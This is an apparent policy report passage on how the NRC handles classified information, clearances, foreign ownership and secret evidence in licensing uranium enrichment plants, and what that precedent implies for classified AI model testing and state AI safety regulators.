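An engineer who needs the secret drawings must have an "access authorisation", the NRC's term for a decision that someone is eligible for a clearance. The company requests it under Part 25 of the NRC's regulations. The request goes to whichever agency oversees security at the site, which may be the NRC or another agency such as the Energy Department (*Approval for processing applicants for access authorization*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations).

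Clearances come in two grades, L and Q. L covers Confidential Restricted Data and most Secret information that is not Restricted Data. Only Q covers Secret Restricted Data, and it requires a deeper background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency normally investigates for both grades, out of public view. This can take months, so a company staffing a new plant has to plan for the wait. Clearance also brings continuing duties, such as reporting changes that bear on whether a person should keep their access. The NRC estimates that about 54 people a year make such a report.

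NRC staff need clearances too, because Section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act makes a background investigation a normal condition of working for the Commission, whatever the job. Unlike the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the NRC can therefore give the secret parts of a case to its own engineers, who can question the company's engineers about the actual drawings. Reviewers still need the right level of clearance and a need to know, so one with only an L clearance can't read Secret Restricted Data about a centrifuge.

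### Clearing the site

The company also needs a facility clearance, which allows the site to hold classified information. The rules are in Part 95 of the eCFR, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*. If another agency has already cleared the site, the NRC can accept that clearance. Otherwise the company submits a security plan, a floor plan and details of any foreign ownership, and the NRC reviews the site's security. Officials can grant an interim clearance to save time. The company needs advance approval for later changes to the floor plan or security procedures, and must renew or confirm its plan every five years.

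Some of the requirements are very specific, such as the ban on using a birthday or telephone number as a lock combination. A hall of centrifuges is too large for a safe, so the company can protect the machines by securing the whole room as a "closed area". Only people with a clearance and a need to know may enter unescorted, and guards or approved locks control the entrances. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian plants aren't making weapons material, may see some classified information with written authorisation, but that authorisation does not cover Restricted Data.

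Part 95 covers classified information only up to the Secret level, because the NRC does not pass Top Secret information to its licensees. Anthropic's first test with the NNSA took place in a Top Secret environment, so an AI regulator that copied these rules would need either to extend them to Top Secret or to have findings written at a lower classification level.

### Foreign owners

Foreign ownership does not rule a company out. Under Part 95, officials ask whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company in a way that could expose secrets. They weigh several things:

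- the threat from foreign intelligence services
- the risk that the technology will leak abroad
- how sensitive the information is
- how far the foreign influence extends
- the company's record of obeying the relevant laws
- any security agreements between the countries

The company's debts can matter as well as who owns its shares. It must report significant changes within 30 days, so selling a stake or borrowing heavily can reopen the question after the plant has its clearance.

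The Kentucky applicant belongs entirely to two foreign companies, one Australian (51%) and one Canadian (49%). Orano, which wants to build a centrifuge plant in Tennessee, is part of a group majority-owned by the French state. The NRC issued a separate *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) for Orano's application. NRC staff accepted both applications for detailed review, but this does not mean they found the ownership acceptable. The public can read who the owners are, but would not normally see the intelligence behind a finding on ownership.

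Foreign ownership can be workable if particular people are kept away from classified information. The company's senior manager and its facility security officer, who must be a US citizen, always need clearances at the site's level. Other directors can go without clearances if the board formally excludes them. It must name them, affirm that they will have no access to classified information, and keep them out of positions from which they could harm the company's classified work. In principle, a foreign investor can then keep its shares and a seat on the board. This is much more selective than the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shut out every foreign national.

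### An application in several parts

An application to enrich uranium falls under Part 70, the NRC's licensing rules for special nuclear material. Section 70.22(m) requires the applicant to describe how it will protect classified matter and equipment. Both applicants asked to file this part after the rest of the application, and NRC staff agreed. The Kentucky company filed its safety report in June 2025 and had until 1 March 2026 to describe its security. Orano applied on 27 March 2026 and had until 21 September. Staff accepted each application for review well before its security deadline, so the classified part need not delay review of the rest. However, a security problem found late could force changes to buildings that staff have already reviewed.

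The NRC puts the public documents in an online library and withholds other parts under its rules on public inspection. Those rules also cover trade secrets, so a reader who finds a missing passage may not be able to tell whether it was withheld for security or commercial reasons. Classified documents go separately, to a special mailing address or by hand.

Sensitive unclassified information and Safeguards Information fall between public and classified material. Safeguards Information mostly concerns the physical protection of nuclear sites and materials. Both hearing notices include a procedure for people considering an objection to request access to these two categories, but it does not cover classified information.

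### What the reviewers can leave unread

NRC staff must judge whether the plant would protect public health and safety and "the common defense and security". They don't need every secret about the enrichment machines to do so. Two of the main dangers at an enrichment plant are an accidental nuclear chain reaction and a release of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the machines, which reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic acid. How bad a release would be depends on how much gas there is and where it goes, not on how efficiently the machines separate isotopes.

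A company can often give the reviewer an upper limit in place of a secret value. If each of 10,000 centrifuges held at most 10 grams of gas (an invented figure), the failure of all of them at once would release at most 100 kilograms. A standard shipping cylinder, whose size is public, holds about 12,500 kilograms. The reviewer could therefore treat the centrifuge hall as a minor source of gas and concentrate on the cylinders, without knowing how fast the machines spin or exactly how much gas each holds. The company would still have to show that the limit is right, and a classification reviewer would have to approve it before it appeared in a public document, because the limit is a fact about the machine.

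Such limits work less well in security reviews. To judge how quickly someone could rearrange a plant to make weapons material, a reviewer has to know a good deal about how well the machines perform. A reviewer who doesn't know what the secret equipment is will also struggle to understand the plan for protecting it.

A developer could use the same method in a safety case for an AI model, by assuming that the model can answer every question in a secret test and arguing that its safeguards would keep those answers from users. A civilian regulator could check much of that argument without seeing the test. The safety case would then depend entirely on the safeguards, and it would fail if someone stole the weights.

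### The public safety evaluation

The staff record their conclusions in a safety evaluation report and an environmental impact statement. The NRC publishes both with some portions withheld, so outsiders can follow the reasoning up to the point where it relies on secret information. For the Kentucky plant, the staff expected to finish the environmental statement in September 2026 and the safety report in January 2027, about 17 months after they accepted the application. The notice does not separate the time spent on secret material from the rest.

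### Hearings with secret evidence

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC licenses an enrichment plant, even if nobody objects. The judges come from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, whose members the NRC describes as independent legal and technical judges. Judges who hear classified evidence need security clearances too.

If no one objects, the only parties are the company and the NRC staff, and both can send people with security clearances. Under the Kentucky notice, the staff file written testimony within seven days of finishing both reviews, and the judges normally have three months after that to decide. The judges decide whether the record contains enough information to support a licence and whether the staff's review was adequate, rather than evaluating the application afresh, so they too can leave much of the secret material unread. This process is quick,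 but everyone with access to the secrets works for either the applicant or the regulator.

States, tribes, local governments and members of the public whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days from the notice to ask for a contested hearing on specific issues. If the hearing involves classified evidence, it follows Subpart I of the NRC's rules of practice, which the eCFR publishes as *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*. The NRC issued these rules in 1976 to protect secrets "with minimum impairment of procedural rights". Their definition of national security information still refers to President Reagan's 1982 secrecy order, which later presidents have replaced twice.

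All parties must keep classified material out of the hearing where practicable, even if everyone present has a clearance. A party that can't avoid using such material must file an unclassified notice giving the material's subject and highest classification level, when it will come up and why it matters. When the party introduces the material, it must also give everyone an unclassified statement of its contents, as accurate and complete as possible. If the judges find the statement covers everything relevant, they exclude the classified document and rely on the statement. If they find the statement inadequate, they must put their reasons on the record.

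An objector who needs the document itself can apply for access, as can the objector's lawyers and experts. Each must get a clearance, for which the NRC may charge a reasonable fee. The application should describe the information, give reasons and name the people who need it. The presiding officer, usually the panel of judges, normally decides. If the information came from another agency, the five-member Commission decides, and the other agency can veto access in writing. This veto matters little when the secrets are a company's own drawings, but in AI most of the secrets would come from the NSA or the weapons laboratories, whose agencies could veto an outsider's access in almost every case.

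Either side can appeal an access decision immediately. If the NRC staff appeal an order granting access, the order is on hold until the appeal ends. Subpart I does not provide for an automatic hold when an objector appeals.

The timetable disadvantages objectors. Subpart I offers access to a "party", a term that covers people the judges have already admitted to the case. An objector therefore apparently has to find a specific fault in the application using public and sensitive unclassified documents before asking to see the classified ones. In the Tennessee case, the judges have 140 days from the notice to rule on who may take part and must aim to issue their decision by day 315, which leaves 175 days. The judges can suspend a case for up to 100 days while people wait for clearances, or longer if everyone agrees or the judges find that a longer wait would not harm the public interest. A full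 100-day pause would leave only 75 days for exchanging evidence, holding the hearing and writing the decision. Judges under orders to avoid delay may prefer to continue with the unclassified statements.

When judges weigh secret evidence that an objector without a clearance couldn't see, they must also take into account that the objector had no chance to rebut it. Such evidence may count for less, though the rule doesn't specify how much less. This gives a company good reason to write a full unclassified statement. At the end of the case, the judges remove any secret material that the record can do without, and the Commission cancels the clearances it granted for the hearing.

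### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent changes concern speed. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and streamline its public hearings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reports that in November the agency rescinded what it called a "discrete number" of its rules of practice, effective immediately. Subpart I was still in force in July 2026.

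The clearance rules have changed little. In December 2025 the NRC set one section of Part 95 to expire on 8 January 2027 unless the agency extends it. Under that section, an interpretation of the rules binds the Commission only if it is a written one by the NRC's General Counsel or the Commission has specifically authorised it. If the section lapses, companies may be less sure whose interpretation of the security rules they can rely on. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Parts 25 and 95 among the rules that a proposal on small reactors would affect. The NRC also planned to finish a broader rule on "Modernizing Security Requirements" on 23 November 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

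The hearing rules have changed more. In March, the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed starting a hearing as soon as practicable after the judges admit an issue, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. The NRC made the rule final in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the final rule has three tracks, and the agency expects to finish most cases in about a year. The rule was due to take effect around the start of December and covers only hearing opportunities that open later, so the Kentucky and Tennessee cases will follow their own notices.

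An early hearing is harder on objectors without clearances. They rely heavily on the safety evaluation that the staff publishes, because the staff has seen the classified material and they haven't. If the hearing comes first, the evaluation may arrive too late to help them.

The March proposal also described the prevailing legal view that informal hearings are enough for every kind of NRC licence except those for enrichment plants. The Kentucky notice, published three days later, kept the formal procedure, which is closer to a trial. In the Tennessee case, the Commission chose a simplified procedure despite its own regulations, arguing that it was more efficient and still met the legal standard for a hearing "on the record". It also said it did not intend to hold a second, uncontested hearing if a contested one took place. NukeWorker's *NRC opens, defines hearing opportunity for Orano's Project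 Ike*, a post on a forum for nuclear workers, reports that Commissioner Matthew Marzano dissented, arguing that the plan bypassed the agency's legal obligations. Subpart I applies under both procedures, but the simplified one gives parties less opportunity to cross-examine witnesses, which matters most to a cleared lawyer who has seen the secret evidence.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed to clarify that companies may start building most nuclear material plants before they have a licence, at their own risk. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* reports that the proposal would not apply to enrichment plants.

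## What the enrichment licensing cases show

The NRC has licensed five commercial enrichment plants since 2006, all designed around machines whose workings are secret. Only the plant in New Mexico makes fuel at full commercial scale. A company in Ohio runs a small group of centrifuges on a site meant for thousands, and two other companies gave up on plants in Idaho and North Carolina. The fifth plant, in Kentucky, received its licence on 30 November 2026. The table leaves out the Idaho plant.

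| Plant | Applied | Licensed | Months | Objections from the public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Energy Services, New Mexico | December 2003 | June 2006 | 30 | Judges heard several, on environmental issues | In operation |
| American Centrifuge Plant, Ohio | August 2004 | April 2007 | 32 | Judges admitted none | Small part running |
| Global Laser Enrichment, North Carolina | June 2009 | September 2012 | 39 | Nobody asked for a hearing | Never built |
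| Global Laser Enrichment, Kentucky | June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 | Judges rejected both requests | Awaiting a decision to invest |

### The centrifuge plants

Louisiana Energy Services, a company led by the European enrichment firm Urenco, faced the only full contest of the four cases. Proposed findings in the NRC record describe two decisions on environmental objections, the first in 2005, and a separate mandatory hearing on the undisputed issues. One of the main arguments was over how the company would dispose of its depleted uranium, the material left after the plant removes most of the uranium-235. The environmental arguments didn't depend on how the centrifuges work. Objectors without clearances were poorly placed to challenge the secret parts of the application, so the lack of objections to those parts is weak evidence that they were sound.

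The Ohio plant used a centrifuge that the Energy Department had developed, so the government was the source of the secrets, as it is in classified AI testing. The applicant, USEC, had once been a government enterprise. According to Power Magazine, the plant's expected output was 3.5 million separative work units a year (the unit measures the effort needed to separate isotopes). USEC couldn't pay for a plant of that size, went bankrupt in 2014 and re-emerged as Centrus.

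Centrus found a smaller use for the site. The original licence capped enrichment at 10%, but some new reactor designs need uranium enriched to nearly 20%. The NRC amended the licence in June 2021, and 16 centrifuges began making this fuel in October 2023. Centrus needed the amendment even though the NRC had reviewed the site and the technology years earlier.

### How the laser process became secret

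Silex Systems, a private Australian company, began developing its laser process in 1992, and USEC bought the right to evaluate it in 1996. Before the technology could move to the United States, the two governments negotiated an agreement, and in 1999 the State Department assessed the risk that it would help spread nuclear weapons.

In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data. The Federal Register (2001) notice is a few sentences long and does not identify them. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), this was the first notice under the department's 1998 rule on privately generated information. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision. They presumably had little reason to, since they wanted to sell to American customers and secrecy also kept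 rivals out.

The case was unusual, but the Energy Department's head of classification later told the Federation of American Scientists that the government had classified at least one other privately developed laser method. A former head of classification recalled that some of a private company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s had also been secret.

### Reviewing an untried process in North Carolina

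By 2009 Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), then a venture of General Electric and Hitachi, held the rights. It applied to build a plant in Wilmington. Nobody had run a laser enrichment plant at full scale, and the licensing judges asked the staff how they had tested GLE's safety case for the laser enrichment part of the plant.

In written answers that the NRC (2012) filed as an exhibit, the staff argued that the main dangers, a chain reaction and a leak of uranium hexafluoride, are the same however a plant separates isotopes. A pressure vessel must meet the same engineering code whether the plant uses lasers or centrifuges. The staff surveyed the company's whole safety analysis and examined selected parts in depth.

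This is a reasonable way to review containers and chain-reaction controls, but it is less convincing for the laser equipment, which might fail in ways that no centrifuge does. The staff relied partly on later inspections, because the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to check that a plant matches its licence before it starts operating. GLE could not put uranium hexafluoride into any section of the plant until the NRC had finished a readiness review.

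The NRC published its overall finding that the plant would not pose an undue risk to workers or the public, along with much of its reasoning on chemical, fire and chain-reaction safety. For detailed discussion of how operators would interact with the equipment, and of the plant's electrical and control systems, the staff's answers cite a non-public version of the safety report. An outside engineer could therefore check the reasoning on chemical, fire and chain-reaction safety more easily than the reasoning on whether people could run the plant safely.

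Secrecy caused one documented delay. The judges held a two-day hearing in July 2012 and had hoped to decide in August. Their *Notice of Expected Date of Initial Decision* (2012) moved the date to September because of the work of protecting classified and other non-public information. The delay was about one month of the 39 between GLE's application and its licence. NRC staff took most of the rest, publishing their safety and environmental reviews 32 months after GLE applied. Secrecy may have slowed those reviews too, but the NRC's announcement of the licence doesn't break down the time they took.

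GLE never built the plant, and in February 2020 it asked the NRC to end the licence. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* on that request found that GLE had received no uranium under the licence and handled no classified information at the site. The site's clearance ended with the licence, but GLE applied separately for its own clearance and continued to run a test loop in Wilmington. The decision to let a company hold secrets is separate from the decision to let it run a plant, so a government could clear an AI developer's staff and offices without licensing its models.

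### Where the Kentucky plant stands

An Australian and a Canadian company now own GLE. Its Kentucky plant, near Paducah, would mainly re-enrich depleted uranium that the Energy Department stores next door. The NRC took 16 months from accepting the application to issuing the licence, about half as long as its earlier reviews. The licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). GLE has started preparing the site but has not made its final decision to invest, so the plant might never be built, like the one in North Carolina.

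Two objectors asked for hearings. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental law group, argued that the Energy Department has no legal power to sell GLE the uranium. It relied on the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which in 2022 called the department's authority "doubtful". The department estimates that the sale, which would cover about 24,300 cylinders, could save over $2 billion. The Council also objected that the NRC's draft environmental review did not address the possibility of a major earthquake, although the plant would stand in a seismic zone on soil that can liquefy.

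GLE and the NRC staff replied that the legality of the sale was outside the scope of licensing, according to *Update on Paducah Enrichment* (2026) by Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of the project. The judges rejected both requests in July because neither objector had shown enough of a personal stake in the outcome, WKMS reported in *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026). The Council, which had relied on a member who lives 17 miles from the site, appealed. The audit office had questioned whether the uranium's owner could legally sell it but couldn't settle the matter, and the NRC licensed the plant to process the uranium with that question unresolved.

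The mandatory hearing would still have let judges question the staff. On 13 July the judges asked the Commission for an adviser on classification, hoping to deal with the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Request to Commission* (2026)). Six weeks later, in *CLI-26-12* (2026), the Commission cancelled the hearing. It formally reopened the contested case, in which the judges had already turned away both objectors, and ruled that that case was the hearing the law required.

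The cancellation probably saved a few months, but it also removed an important source of public information. In 2012 the judges' questions had led the staff to explain how they reviewed an untried process.

### The dispute over proliferation

The NRC's rules guard against theft of nuclear material and leaks of classified designs. In November 2010 the American Physical Society, which represents research physicists, asked it to consider a wider danger, that a successful new process might make it easier for other countries to produce bomb material in secret. The Society proposed a one-sentence rule requiring every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing plant to assess the proliferation risks of building and running it. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.)

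The petition, summarised in the NRC's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society* (2010), argued that the relevant facts were spread across an application and that nobody was required to put them together. It listed questions that might go unanswered:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the process need unusual parts whose purchase would give a secret plant away?

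The Society pointed out that GLE had already carried out such an assessment without revealing secrets, delaying the project or adding much to its cost. It also argued that the rule would fit the NRC's existing duty to decide whether a licence would harm "the common defense and security".

The NRC refused in June 2013. *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) argued mainly that a company lacks access to the intelligence needed to write a useful assessment. The State Department and other agencies have that intelligence, and they had assessed the laser process in 1999. GLE had not submitted its own assessment, and the NRC had not considered it. The NRC added that its rules on guards, clearances, exports and accounting for nuclear material already dealt with the risk. It did not consider in licensing whether a licence would prove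 to other countries that a technology works.

This argument about intelligence is a good one against the petition as written, which made the applicant responsible for the assessment, but it isn't a reason to keep a government agency from assessing each new plant. The 1999 assessment supported a decision to let a process still under development into the country, ten years before anyone applied to build a plant. The law required that assessment only because the technology was foreign. For a process developed entirely in the United States, the inventor must report the discovery to the Energy Department or file for a patent, and the department decides what is secret. The NRC said it was confident that this was enough.

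The NRC's answer on detection is weaker. It argued that GLE's North Carolina plant would be easy to find because the site would cover nearly 100 acres and the main building about 600,000 square feet. But that plant was designed for 6 million separative work units a year, and by a common estimate it takes about 5,000 to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A secret plant could therefore be roughly a thousandth of the size and still produce enough for a bomb every year. The NRC also expected laser plants to leave distinctive traces in the environment, which is a better argument, but outsiders can't easily check it.

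The petition had broad support, although most of the 2,389 people who commented sent the same form email. Only two letters opposed it. The NRC was still considering the petition when it licensed the North Carolina plant, 22 months after the physicists filed it. After the NRC rejected the petition, the Society argued in *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013) that the rule would have raised the barrier to proliferation immediately.

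The commissioners gave the physicists a little of what they wanted. In *Staff Requirements* (2013), a memorandum approving the refusal, they told NRC staff to check periodically whether the rules were strong enough for technologies the agency had never licensed. They also suggested that future applicants consider the physicists' questions while designing a plant, though the NRC would not need to review the answers. They acknowledged that the agency's rules and guidance used the word "proliferation" in a few places without defining it.

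### How far the precedent carries over to AI

The NRC sometimes refuses a licence. In 1997 its judges declined to authorise an earlier plant Louisiana Energy Services had planned in Louisiana, because they had doubts about how the company had chosen a site next to two Black communities. The company withdrew the following year. More often, applicants change their plans because the NRC could refuse. In North Carolina, the staff found that the standard guidance on earthquakes was not good enough for the site, and GLE changed its approach.

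An AI tester who finds a weakness has no such leverage. The Commerce Department's export-control letter of June 2026 was a poor substitute because Anthropic had no application under review and no published standard to meet. Only Congress could fully reproduce the NRC's position.

When GLE applied in 2009, the laser process had been classified for eight years, so the company and the reviewers had a settled basis for deciding which passages to withhold. Reviewers of an AI model's answers about nuclear weapons would have a similar basis, because the Energy Department already has classification guides for the subject. If a model worked out a new way to enrich uranium, the developer would arguably have the same duty to report it that a human inventor has.

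This approach would work poorly for hacking, where the secret benchmark is only months old. After USEC bought its rights in the laser process, the government took five years to decide which parts were secret. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. The Kentucky judges' request for an adviser suggests that even a settled guide leaves room for judgement.

**A design that stays fixed.** This difference is smaller than it first appears, because the NRC does not require a plant's design to stay fixed. One topic at the North Carolina hearing was "Licensing an Evolving Design". Under the NRC's rules, a company can change its plant without asking unless the change falls into certain categories. It needs approval for a change that:

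- creates a new kind of serious accident
- introduces a technology that the company has never used
- removes a safety feature without an equivalent replacement
- alters the only feature that prevents a serious accident

Inspectors check a sample of the other changes afterwards. GLE also needed specific approval to supply customers with uranium enriched above 5%, although its licence allowed up to 8%.

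An AI regulator could adapt most of this list. A developer might be free to update a model but need a new review before removing a classifier or changing the only safeguard against a particular misuse. The first category would be harder to adapt. An engineer can usually tell from the drawings whether a new valve creates a new kind of accident, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do after more training. The developer would have to test each version to find out whether that version needed permission. Even the Kentucky review took 16 months, far longer than a leading model stays at the frontier.

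As the applicant, GLE had to show that its plant met the NRC's requirements, and the staff checked its analysis. In classified AI testing, the government looks for the danger, and a model can go on sale because the testers found nothing or ran out of time. Requiring developers to prove safety would help most with safeguards, because a developer knows its own filters better than anyone and could be required to show how often they fail.

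It would help much less with secret dangers. Judging whether a model would help a foreign weapons programme takes intelligence that a private company lacks, as the NRC argued about enrichment against the physicists. A developer without clearances couldn't prove that its model's answers about warheads were harmless, however good its staff were. The weapons laboratories or the intelligence agencies would have to make that judgement. Unless the law required a new one for each model, they could rely on an assessment from years earlier, as the government did with laser enrichment.

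## How classified findings can reach regulators without clearances

The NRC can assign a cleared engineer to read a company's secret drawings, but most of the civilian bodies that supervise AI developers have no cleared staff. State Attorneys General can sue a company for misleading the public about nuclear risk, but weapons laboratories hold the best evidence on that risk and have no obligation to share it with them.

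### What each body may demand

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois largely share their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the big developers will operate in those states anyway. All three laws treat a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They list expert-level help with a nuclear weapon as one way this could happen, so the NNSA's tests are directly relevant to what state officials are supposed to watch.

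The laws exclude information that is already public in a substantially similar form. A state official can look up the public version of a model's answer, but only someone who knows the secret answer can tell whether the model corrected a mistake in the public version.

California's law is the one already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The act gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand the records behind a summary. The publishing duty covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework, so a company that treats NNSA testing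 as a separate favour to the government could argue that it need not summarise that testing.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March and that it puts a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require developers to file any unclassified statement that federal testers give them. However, it has few staff to pursue this, and made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight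 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent firm with technical expertise in frontier AI safety every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes, though the developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid notes. State officials get the audit report only with redactions, so a private firm may know more than the state it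 reports to. But the bill doesn't require anyone at the firm to hold a clearance, and an auditor without one could see trade secrets but not a classified finding. The audit assesses whether the company followed its framework, which the company could do fully while relying on a badly designed federal test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents. It has long held that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a claim before making it, and that a company that says tests prove something must have those tests. These rules would apply to a developer that advertised "federal experts found no significant nuclear uplift," and the FTC could demand whatever the company had received from the government. As a federal agency, the FTC could also get clearances for its staff more easily than a state could, but the NNSA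 would still decide whether the FTC needed to know the rest of the findings.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, but it has no right to classified US information. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for more than the American states do. Signatories give the office their model safety reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. Because of that exception, the office is no more entitled to classified findings than California's regulators are.

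### Redactions and federal contracts

The three state laws have almost the same rule on redactions. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the full text for five years.

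The developer decides what to redact, without prior approval from a state official. A company has a reason to call an embarrassing passage sensitive, and an official without a clearance can't easily verify the claim. The simplest check is to ask who wanted the passage removed. If the NNSA told the company to remove it, the agency can confirm that in a letter without revealing the passage. If no agency did, the company should have to explain why it removed the passage.

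A state that won an argument over a redaction would still learn only what the developer knows, because the file that the developer keeps for five years contains nothing else. Anthropic says the NNSA gives it high-level metrics and guidance, so the questions, transcripts and grading notes stay with the laboratory whatever a state court orders Anthropic to produce.

California's act also makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a testing contract forbids the company to disclose results, the state's publishing duty does not apply to them. But the Commerce Department's agreements with developers are memoranda of understanding, which may not count as contracts, and a clause that only discourages disclosure would not strictly conflict with the act. California's Attorney General could reasonably ask to see the clause. In New York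 and Illinois, whose acts lack this exception, a developer would have to rely on the redaction rule or argue that federal secrecy law overrides the state's.

In New York, the office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but developers who choose that route must send the office copies of their federal reports when they file them. If the federal government adopted such a rule and classified the reports, developers couldn't send those copies without breaking classification rules. The office would then need to accept an unclassified version, and it would be sensible for its regulations to allow this in advance.

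California also bars developers from using contracts to stop their safety staff from reporting a substantial danger to the Attorney General. This protects employees from their employer, but not from federal prosecution for disclosing classified information to an uncleared state lawyer. The act also protects reports to "a federal authority", which is the only safe recipient for the classified part of a complaint, and only if the person receiving it has the right clearance and a need to know.

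### What federal agencies owe them

No federal law or order requires the NNSA, the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre to give these regulators a finding. Under the June 2026 order, officials may share their assessments of models' hacking ability with developers and researchers. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as extending federal cyber tools and services to state and local authorities. The order treats states as possible victims of hacking who need help with their defences, but gives them no part in judging the models.

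A state legislature can't order a federal agency to share its classified findings. A subpoena would probably fail too. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951) that a federal employee could not be punished for obeying a department's order to withhold its records, and federal agencies routinely rely on that case when state courts subpoena their files. A request under the Freedom of Information Act would probably fail as well, because the act exempts classified records and those that another statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, keeps secret.

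Federal agencies can still choose to share unclassified summaries. The Energy Department could send one to a state now, and a developer could ask for one that it was free to pass on. The state laws' confidentiality rules should make this easier. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from their public records laws, though an agency would want to check that the exemption also covered a summary from the federal government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could share unclassified summaries the same way, but not classified ones, because "confidential" in state law is unrelated to the federal secrecy level called Confidential.

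### A safety case with one secret claim

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and writes a safety case for it. Its main claim is that the release won't noticeably raise the risk of someone building a nuclear weapon. The argument underneath has five parts:

1. Federal experts found no significant nuclear uplift.
2. The version they tested is at least as capable as the one on sale.
3. The model doesn't give much help with stealing or enriching uranium, according to open tests.
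4. Safeguards block most dangerous requests anyway.
5. Thieves are unlikely to get the weights.

A reviewer without a clearance can check some things about a model that has undergone classified testing. Published methods exist for openly testing its knowledge of enrichment, and an auditor can attack its safeguards and inspect the developer's security. An auditor could also check that the model on sale is the one that was tested, if the testers record a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would compute the fingerprint of the model on sale at the developer's premises and compare it with the recorded one. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which would change the fingerprint. They would then have to show with open tests that the compressed version was no more capable than the original.

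A reviewer without a clearance can confirm that a test took place, who ran it and when, and can look for contradictions. For example, a model might do far better than its predecessor on unclassified nuclear questions while the classified verdict stays the same. But the reviewer has to trust that the questions were hard enough, that the graders were right, and that "significant" was defined sensibly.

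How far the reviewer should trust the claim depends mainly on the share of dangerous models the test would wrongly clear, which the claim leaves out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model gives real uplift, and that the testers clear 95% of harmless models. If they also clear 10% of dangerous ones, a clean verdict cuts the suspicion to under 3%. If they clear half of the dangerous ones, it falls only to about 12%. A reviewer who sees only the verdict can't tell which case applies.

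The testers could estimate how often graders catch dangerous answers without revealing any test questions. They could mix 20 answers that weapons designers know to be dangerous in with those the graders mark, and report how many the graders caught. Catching 19 would put the true rate between about 75% and nearly 100%, which is a wide range but much better than no estimate. A harder exercise would be to fine-tune a model on weapons material inside the laboratory and see whether the whole test flags it.

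The claim itself also needs rewriting. As it stands, a company could repeat it for years about a model that has changed several times.

| | What the bare claim leaves open | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Significant" to whom? | No answer that the graders judged would save a small group without weapons experience more than a month |
| Scope | Design, materials, or both? | Weapon design only; enrichment, theft and radiological weapons not tested |
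| Date | Which tools did testers compare it with? | Tested 1–26 March 2027, against internet search and free models available on 1 March |
| Model version | With or without refusals? | Weights with the stated fingerprint, refusals removed, no fine-tuning |
| Confidence | How hard did they try? | No dangerous answer in 300 independent requests; graders caught 19 of 20 planted ones |

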